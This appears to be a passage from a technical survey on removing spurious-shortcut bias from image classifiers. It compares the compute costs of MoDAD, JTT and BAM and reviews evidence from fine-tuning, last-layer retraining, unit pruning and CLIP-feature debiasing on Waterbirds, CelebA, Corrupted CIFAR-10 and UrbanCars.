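MoDAD needs three training runs: one for the GCE network that finds the exceptions, one for the ERM network and one for fine-tuning. A developer who already has the ERM network needs only the other two. JTT needs two runs, and BAM needs a single run with a change of data partway through.

Counting runs is misleading, however, because their lengths differ so much. On Waterbirds, JTT's final model processes roughly 9 million images, training for up to 300 epochs of about 30,000 images each, and its identification run adds about 0.3 million. With one draw per training image in each epoch, MoDAD processes about 0.24 million images to train the GCE network and 0.6 million in fine-tuning, including the added copies. Even if MoDAD's ERM network trained for 300 epochs, the total would be about 2.3 million, a quarter of JTT's.

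Tuning can take more compute than any of these runs. Li and colleagues list three values each for BAM's λ, T and μ on Waterbirds, giving 27 combinations. JTT has fewer settings of its own, but Liu and colleagues also tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength. A method with fixed settings avoids this tuning if those settings suit the new dataset.

Jung and colleagues measured actual times on Corrupted CIFAR-10, using one type of graphics card:

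| Procedure | Minutes |
|---|---|
| ERM | 22.6 |
| LfF | 33.6 |
| Feature shuffling | 53.2 |
| SelecMix | 352.5 |
| Self-influence selection | 11.5 |
| Fine-tuning for 100 updates | 1.1 |

Jung and colleagues report 12.5 minutes for selection and fine-tuning together, and compare this with the full training times of the other methods. Their figure excludes the time to train the network being repaired. If the developer has to train an ERM network first, the total is about 35 minutes, slightly more than LfF. Running the three selection networks in parallel would reduce the total to about 27 minutes. The timings also mix two software libraries, so small differences are unreliable. Fine-tuning itself takes very little time here, and whether the whole procedure saves time depends mainly on whether a trained network already exists.

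## Whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut the network has already learned

Fine-tuning a biased network on rebalanced batches usually helps it classify more bias-conflicting images correctly, but this may not remove the shortcut. The network may still detect the background as well as before and only rely on it less when classifying. On some data, fine-tuning barely reduces even that reliance. The outcome seems to depend on whether the fine-tuning data contain examples that contradict the shortcut.

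### Networks that ignore the same changes

The main case against fine-tuning comes from Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They compare networks by the changes to an image that each one ignores. A change replaces a single attribute, such as the background or the object's shape, with a random value and leaves the rest of the image alone. A network with weights θ is *invariant* to a change A if the change does not raise its average loss on the dataset D:

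L(D; θ) = E_α L(A^α(D); θ),

where α is the new value of the attribute and E_α is the average over such values. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to exactly the same changes. A network that recognises birds by their shape and one that recognises them by the background may both fit the training set perfectly, but they are not similar, because a new background harms only the second.

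This definition is all-or-nothing, so it is a harsh standard for debiasing. Suppose a network loses 25 points of accuracy on unusual backgrounds before fine-tuning and only 3 points after. Most developers would call the debiasing a success, but the two networks can still count as mechanistically similar because neither is invariant to the background.

### Linear connectivity

Lubana and colleagues relate this notion to the straight line between two networks' weights. A point on the line is a network with the weights

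θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1.

The two networks are *linearly connected* if the loss along the line never rises above the corresponding mix of the losses at its ends:

L(D; θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(D; θ₁) + tL(D; θ₂).

If the loss is 0.05 at both ends of the line between two networks and 1.2 at the midpoint, a barrier separates them. A barrier can also appear between networks that compute the same thing, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the output. Lubana and colleagues therefore also match up the neurons of the two networks before they check the loss along the line.

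They conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if a barrier remains after such matching. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and their experiments support it for deeper networks. Earlier research had found that fine-tuned networks often stay linearly connected to their starting point, which suggests that fine-tuning may not change how a network decides.

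The conjecture alone does not justify that suspicion. It holds that a barrier between two solutions implies different mechanisms, but solutions with no barrier between them can also use different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues give the example of a system of linear equations, where any two solutions are linearly connected, whichever features they use. The evidence that fine-tuning can preserve a shortcut comes from experiments.

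### The box experiments

In one of these experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to between 60% and 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, in a position that depended on the image's class. They trained a ResNet-18 on the mix of images with and without boxes, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes.

They tested the resulting network on four versions of the test set. The first has no boxes, the second has boxes in the position that matches the class, and the third has boxes in random positions. In the fourth, the box still indicates the correct class, but the picture behind it is a random one. A network that ignores the box should score about the same on the first three versions and about 10% on the last.

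| Training images with a box | Method | No box | Fitting box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 60% | Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| 60% | Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
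| 90% | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 90% | Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | Last-layer retraining | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| 90% | Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned networks still followed the box about 90% of the time when the picture was random. This would not have shown up on a test set without boxes, where ordinary fine-tuning and the remedy scored within about 3 points of each other.

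At a large learning rate, the fine-tuned networks did become invariant to the box, and a barrier appeared between them and their starting point. Lubana and colleagues warn that large rates also distort the useful features, so fine-tuning may then need about as much data as training from scratch.

Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss on the box-free images:

L = CE(D_clean; θ) + E_t |1 − CE(D_box; θ(t))| + (1/K) Σ_k ‖m_k(D_box) − m_k(D_clean)‖²

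Here θ(t) is a random point on the line between the current network and the original one, K is the number of classes, and m_k is the average feature vector of class k. The middle term is smallest when the loss along the line is about 1, so it creates a loss barrier and drives the network away from its old solution. The last term favours a solution in which the box does not change a class's average features.

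The remedy worked well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together indicate one of a hundred classes. With boxes in 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the repaired network still followed the box on 46.0% of random images. The remedy also needs a set of images known to lack the shortcut, which a developer can't assemble without knowing what the shortcut is.

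### Why images without the shortcut correct so little

In these experiments, the box in a training image is either in the position that matches the class or absent, and the fine-tuning images have no box. MoDAD and BAM instead fine-tune on images in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

A classifier with two weights shows why this matters. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the score be wa + vc, where a is the evidence from the object and c the evidence from the shortcut. Both take the values +1 or −1, and c is 0 if the shortcut is absent. If p is the probability of the correct label, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the shortcut's weight v is

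−yc(1 − p).

When the shortcut is absent, c = 0 and the derivative is zero, so fine-tuning on such images does not change v. When the shortcut contradicts the label, yc = −1 and every update lowers v.

Suppose biased training has left a weight of w = 1 on the object and v = 3 on the shortcut, and the learning rate is 0.5. On a bias-conflicting example, the object contributes 1 towards the correct label and the shortcut contributes 3 against it, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.12. One update raises w and lowers v by 0.44. After three updates on such examples, w = 2.11 and v = 1.89, and the classifier gets the example right. Training on examples without the shortcut also raises w, but v stays at 3, and w takes almost 40 updates to overtake it.

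Deep networks separate the two kinds of evidence less cleanly than the example does. Updates on images without the box also change layers that process the box, which may be why larger learning rates reduced the network's reliance on it. But the example suggests that Lubana and colleagues' results apply mainly to fine-tuning on clean data, and much less to MoDAD's batches. On Waterbirds, Jung and colleagues' fine-tuning raised an ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6% in 100 updates, which would hardly be possible if the network still relied on the background for most of its answers. Repeating the box experiment with fine-tuning images whose boxes are in the wrong position would test this directly.

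The box experiments do give one reason for caution about MoDAD. The lower learning rate preserved more of the shortcut in those experiments, and MoDAD fine-tunes at a very low rate. If MoDAD's identification step also flags few real exceptions, then with so few examples and such small steps, fine-tuning may not change the network much.

### When a trained starting point helps

A warm start is training that begins from the weights of an earlier run on the same or a related task. It helps if the earlier run produced features that the new run can use, and it may do harm if those features are poor and the learning rate is too low for training to replace them.

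In the most extreme box experiment, every training image had a box, and the network learned nothing about the objects because it never needed to. Fine-tuning then changed how the network classified images even at a small learning rate, since the network had no useful features to carry over. A similar effect may explain why, in the table, fine-tuning at the medium rate removed more of the reliance on the box when 90% of the training images had one than when 60% did.

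This is also consistent with the earlier results, in which starting from a biased network helped BAM, whose network was pretrained, but hurt MoDAD on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the network was not. Whether to keep a biased network depends on how much it has learned about the intended feature, and its accuracy on bias-conflicting images is a poor measure of this.

### Refitting only the last layer

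A better test is to replace the last layer and freeze the rest of the network. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns them into class scores. If a bird classifier's features describe both the bird and the background, a new last layer can rely on the bird without any change to the rest of the network.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), as Qiu and colleagues describe it, freezes the feature extractor of an ERM network and fits a new last layer on held-out data with equally many examples from each group. The resulting classifier performs about as well as a network trained end to end with group DRO. An ERM network can therefore contain the features it needs to classify waterbirds on land, even though its original last layer uses them poorly.

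Last-layer retraining works in DFR but failed in the box experiments of Lubana and colleagues because the retraining data differ. DFR's held-out set contains bias-conflicting examples, so a last layer that relies on the shortcut has a high loss. Lubana and colleagues used images without the box, so the new layer can give the box's features almost any weight without increasing the loss.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu and colleagues, needs no group labels to fit the new layer. It trains an ERM network to convergence on 80% of the training set and sets the other 20% aside. It then computes a fixed weight for each example in the second part:

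μᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the ERM network gives the correct label, and β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, which balances the classes. The setting γ controls how much extra weight goes to examples that the network gets wrong. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.10 weighs 42 times as much as one of the same class with p̂ = 0.95. This ratio cannot exceed e^4.4, or about 81, which is close to the relative weight of 76 that MoDAD gives the exceptions in Waterbirds.

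The new last layer φ minimises

Σᵢ μᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; φ) + λ‖φ − φ̂‖²,

where φ̂ is the old last layer. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, which matters because the held-out part is small. For Waterbirds it has about 960 images, of which only about 11 show waterbirds on land.

On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, AFR gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. The two bias-conflicting groups together get 46%, although they make up only 5% of the images. AFR does this without early stopping or a special loss. It computes the weights on held-out images, because an ERM network may have memorised every exception in its training data but still tends to misclassify exceptions it has never seen. Holding out these images leaves a fifth less data for training the feature extractor.

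Fitting the new layer often takes less than a minute because the features are computed only once. But Qiu and colleagues still use group labels on a validation set to choose γ and λ.

### Balance in the held-out data

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported in 2023 that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training set. If so, refitting would have some benefit apart from rebalancing. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues looked for the source of this benefit in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) and concluded that refitting does little apart from rebalancing.

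They first suspected a phenomenon called neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class gather around the class average late in training. The majority group would dominate that average and bias the last layer, while held-out images would stay spread out and allow a better boundary. Three measurements went against this idea:

- The spread of the training features stayed roughly level after the first few epochs, even when training continued for more than three times the usual number of steps.
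- The refitted layer was still far from the boundary with the largest margin after ten times the usual number of steps.
- The margin of a group, meaning the distance of its nearest correctly classified example from the boundary, said little about that group's test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the correlation was below 0.3 for every group.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the size of each set fixed. Refitting the last layer generally beat ERM only if the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it did harm if the held-out set was less balanced. When the benchmarks kept their natural imbalance and no class balancing was used, refitting was never clearly better than ERM.

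According to Hill and colleagues, AFR works because its weights implicitly balance the groups. They also attribute the 2023 results to balancing. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poorly chosen class-balancing method had made the ERM networks worse, so refitting had more to correct.

The same experiments also give some reason to keep a biased network. A last layer fitted on data with a given group ratio performed about as well as an entire network trained on data with that ratio. The correlation between the two across ratios averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and over 0.99 on CivilComments. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), and each coefficient comes from only five ratios. Still, if training the whole network on balanced data helps little more than fitting only the last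 layer on it, biased training can't have damaged the features much. All of these networks started from pretrained weights, so the result may not extend to networks that learn everything from the biased data.

Refitting the last layer can also reverse the collapse in worst-group accuracy that long class-balanced training causes. On CelebA, networks trained with upweighted classes had very low worst-group accuracy, but fitting a new class-balanced last layer raised it to match that of the best ERM networks. The networks had evidently kept the useful features, and the damage was mostly in the last layer.

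Hill and colleagues found the same kind of collapse when they balanced the groups instead of the classes. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting both led to large drops in worst-group accuracy during training. On Waterbirds, only upweighting lowered it, and the decline was mild. Fine-tuning on group-balanced batches can therefore still hurt the minority groups, even though the shortcut no longer predicts the label in those batches. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network for a long time on repeated minority examples should watch for a late decline, and could try refitting the last layer if it happens.

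### Less biased networks inside biased ones

Refitting the last layer shows only what the final features contain. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) looked for less biased networks inside biased ones by removing neurons and filters without changing the remaining weights.

BISE attaches a learnable number m to each neuron or filter, keeping the unit if m is at least zero and switching it off otherwise. It learns these numbers by minimising a classification loss that balances the groups, plus a penalty on how much the remaining features reveal about the shortcut. With ten classes and 95% of images bias-aligned (ρ = 0.95), each bias-conflicting image gets 171 times the weight of a bias-aligned one. The bias-conflicting images then have nine times the total weight of the bias-aligned ones, which is the ratio at which a shortcut with ten values stops predicting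 the label.

The table gives test accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10. For the last row, De Moura Matos and colleagues also fine-tuned the remaining weights with the same balanced loss.

| | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.98 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network | 47.2% | 33.4% | 26.9% | 22.0% |
| After removal of units | 55.4% | 42.8% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| After removal and fine-tuning | 57.2% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 34.2% |

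At ρ = 0.95, removing 82% of the parameters raised accuracy by 8 points, and fine-tuning added only 2 more. Most of the gain therefore came from what the biased network had already learned. At ρ = 0.995, removing parameters didn't improve accuracy, and fine-tuning added 12 points. When exceptions to the shortcut are rarer, the network seems to learn less about the objects themselves, so its weights have to change more.

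Removing units from a biased network improved accuracy mainly when the loss used to choose them was balanced, and balance was also the main source of the gain in last-layer retraining. On a digit dataset with coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 88.9% for the biased network, 91.9% after learning which units to keep with an ordinary loss, and 96.0% with the balanced loss. A penalty on shortcut information added just 0.1 points. Removal alone did not help, since removing units at random or by the size of their weights never beat the full network.

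These experiments used true shortcut labels. A test on CelebA instead used the predictions of a network trained for one epoch, and accuracy on an unbiased test set rose from 76.5% to 87.5%. The 87.5% figure is probably optimistic because it is an average over the three best seeds.

The method did much worse with two shortcuts at once. On digits with a separate background colour on each side, accuracy on images that contradicted both colours rose from 5.2% to only 7.7%, or to 13.7% with fine-tuning. The network could still use one colour when it couldn't use the other, so it may never have learned much about the digits.

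In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) change just one weight. They treat the shortcut as a class, find the weight that contributes most to recognising it, and compute a new value for that weight that cancels the shortcut's effect. Like DFR, their method assumes that biased networks have also learned the intended features.

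### Debiasing frozen features on UrbanCars

UrbanCars also has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car, but here the frozen features held more information than a standard classifier used. Mertia and colleagues applied different debiasing methods to CLIP features and then fitted linear classifiers on them. PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot use a language model to identify likely shortcuts and remove the corresponding directions from the features. FairerCLIP needs a person to name the shortcut.

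| Features under the linear classifier | Accuracy in the worst group with both shortcuts misleading |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 38.71% |
| PRISM | 3.23% |
| RoboShot | 8.06% |
| FairerCLIP | 8.06% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.29% |
| Method of Mertia and colleagues | 81.18% |

The figures of 38.71% and 81.18% are directly comparable, since both measure the same groups with the same type of classifier on the same CLIP features. The single-run scores are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the worst group has only 62 images, so each image changes the score by 1.6 points. Even with so few images, a difference of 42 points is far too large to be due to chance.

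The uncorrected classifier's overall accuracy is less clear, because Mertia and colleagues list it as 81.18% in their main results and 83.87% in their supplement. The first figure happens to equal their method's worst-group score. Only the second fits the 45.16-point gap they report between the uncorrected classifier's overall and worst-group accuracy. If that figure is right, their method's overall accuracy of 90.59% is an improvement of about 7 points.

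When Mertia and colleagues gave PRISM the two true shortcuts, its score rose from 3.23% to 17.74%, still less than half the score of the uncorrected features. The directions for background and object overlap considerably (a cosine similarity of 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other. Some methods did better when they classified images by similarity to text descriptions of the classes. With that rule, FairerCLIP reached 58.06% and SEM reached 61.29%.

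The new method searches for pairs of images that have very similar features but belong to different classes, so it can be used without knowing what the shortcuts are. Of the 986 most similar cross-class pairs, which the method selects, 94.8% share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all cross-class pairs. The method then learns a matrix W that pushes the selected pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. Finally, it fits a linear classifier v on the transformed features Wx, after scaling them to length 1.

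Apart from the classifier's constant term, the new rule is a linear classifier on the uncorrected features, because scaling a vector to length 1 doesn't change the sign of v·Wx, and v·Wx equals (Wᵀv)·x. CLIP's features therefore already allowed a linear rule with a worst-group accuracy of around 81%, but ordinary training on the biased data produced one with 38.71%.

CLIP was not trained on UrbanCars, so this result doesn't show that a network can recover from a shortcut it learned on the same data. The choice of encoder also matters a lot. With features from DINOv3, a newer image-only model, an uncorrected linear classifier reached 80.65%, and the correction added only about 3 points.

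### Debiased networks still contain the shortcut

If biased networks keep the intended feature, debiased ones might also keep the shortcut. *BiasFlow* tested this on CelebA with ResNet-18 networks in two ways. One was to train a new last layer on the original biased data while keeping the rest of the network frozen. The other was to train the entire network on those data for 30 more epochs in the ordinary way. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

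| Original method | Before | New last layer, biased data | 30 more epochs of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| LfF | 58.7% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% |

Group DRO nearly doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy, but training a new last layer erased the gain. New last layers trained on group-balanced data, however, reached 79% to 84% worst-group accuracy on all of the frozen networks, including the ERM one. A separate linear classifier predicted gender from each network's features with 90% to 93% accuracy. The features of biased and debiased networks thus seem to support much the same range of good and bad classifiers.

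Class imbalance could also explain the low scores for blond men, so they don't prove that the new layer relies on gender. Only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, and a last layer fitted on the raw data will lean towards "not blond" whether or not it uses gender. Fitting the last layer on class-balanced data that kept the correlation between hair colour and gender would separate the two causes.

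*BiasFlow* also proposes a penalty that reduces the distance between the average features of men and women in each class. It requires shortcut labels. With this penalty, group DRO kept 64.1% worst-group accuracy under a new biased last layer, compared with 40.7% without it, and the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. But after 30 more epochs of ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4%, hardly better than without the penalty.

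*BiasFlow* did not test MoDAD or BAM, but neither method has a term that removes the shortcut from the features, and there is no obvious reason for their gains to last longer than those of JTT or group DRO. A developer who later updates a debiased network on new data with the old correlation will probably have to debias it again.
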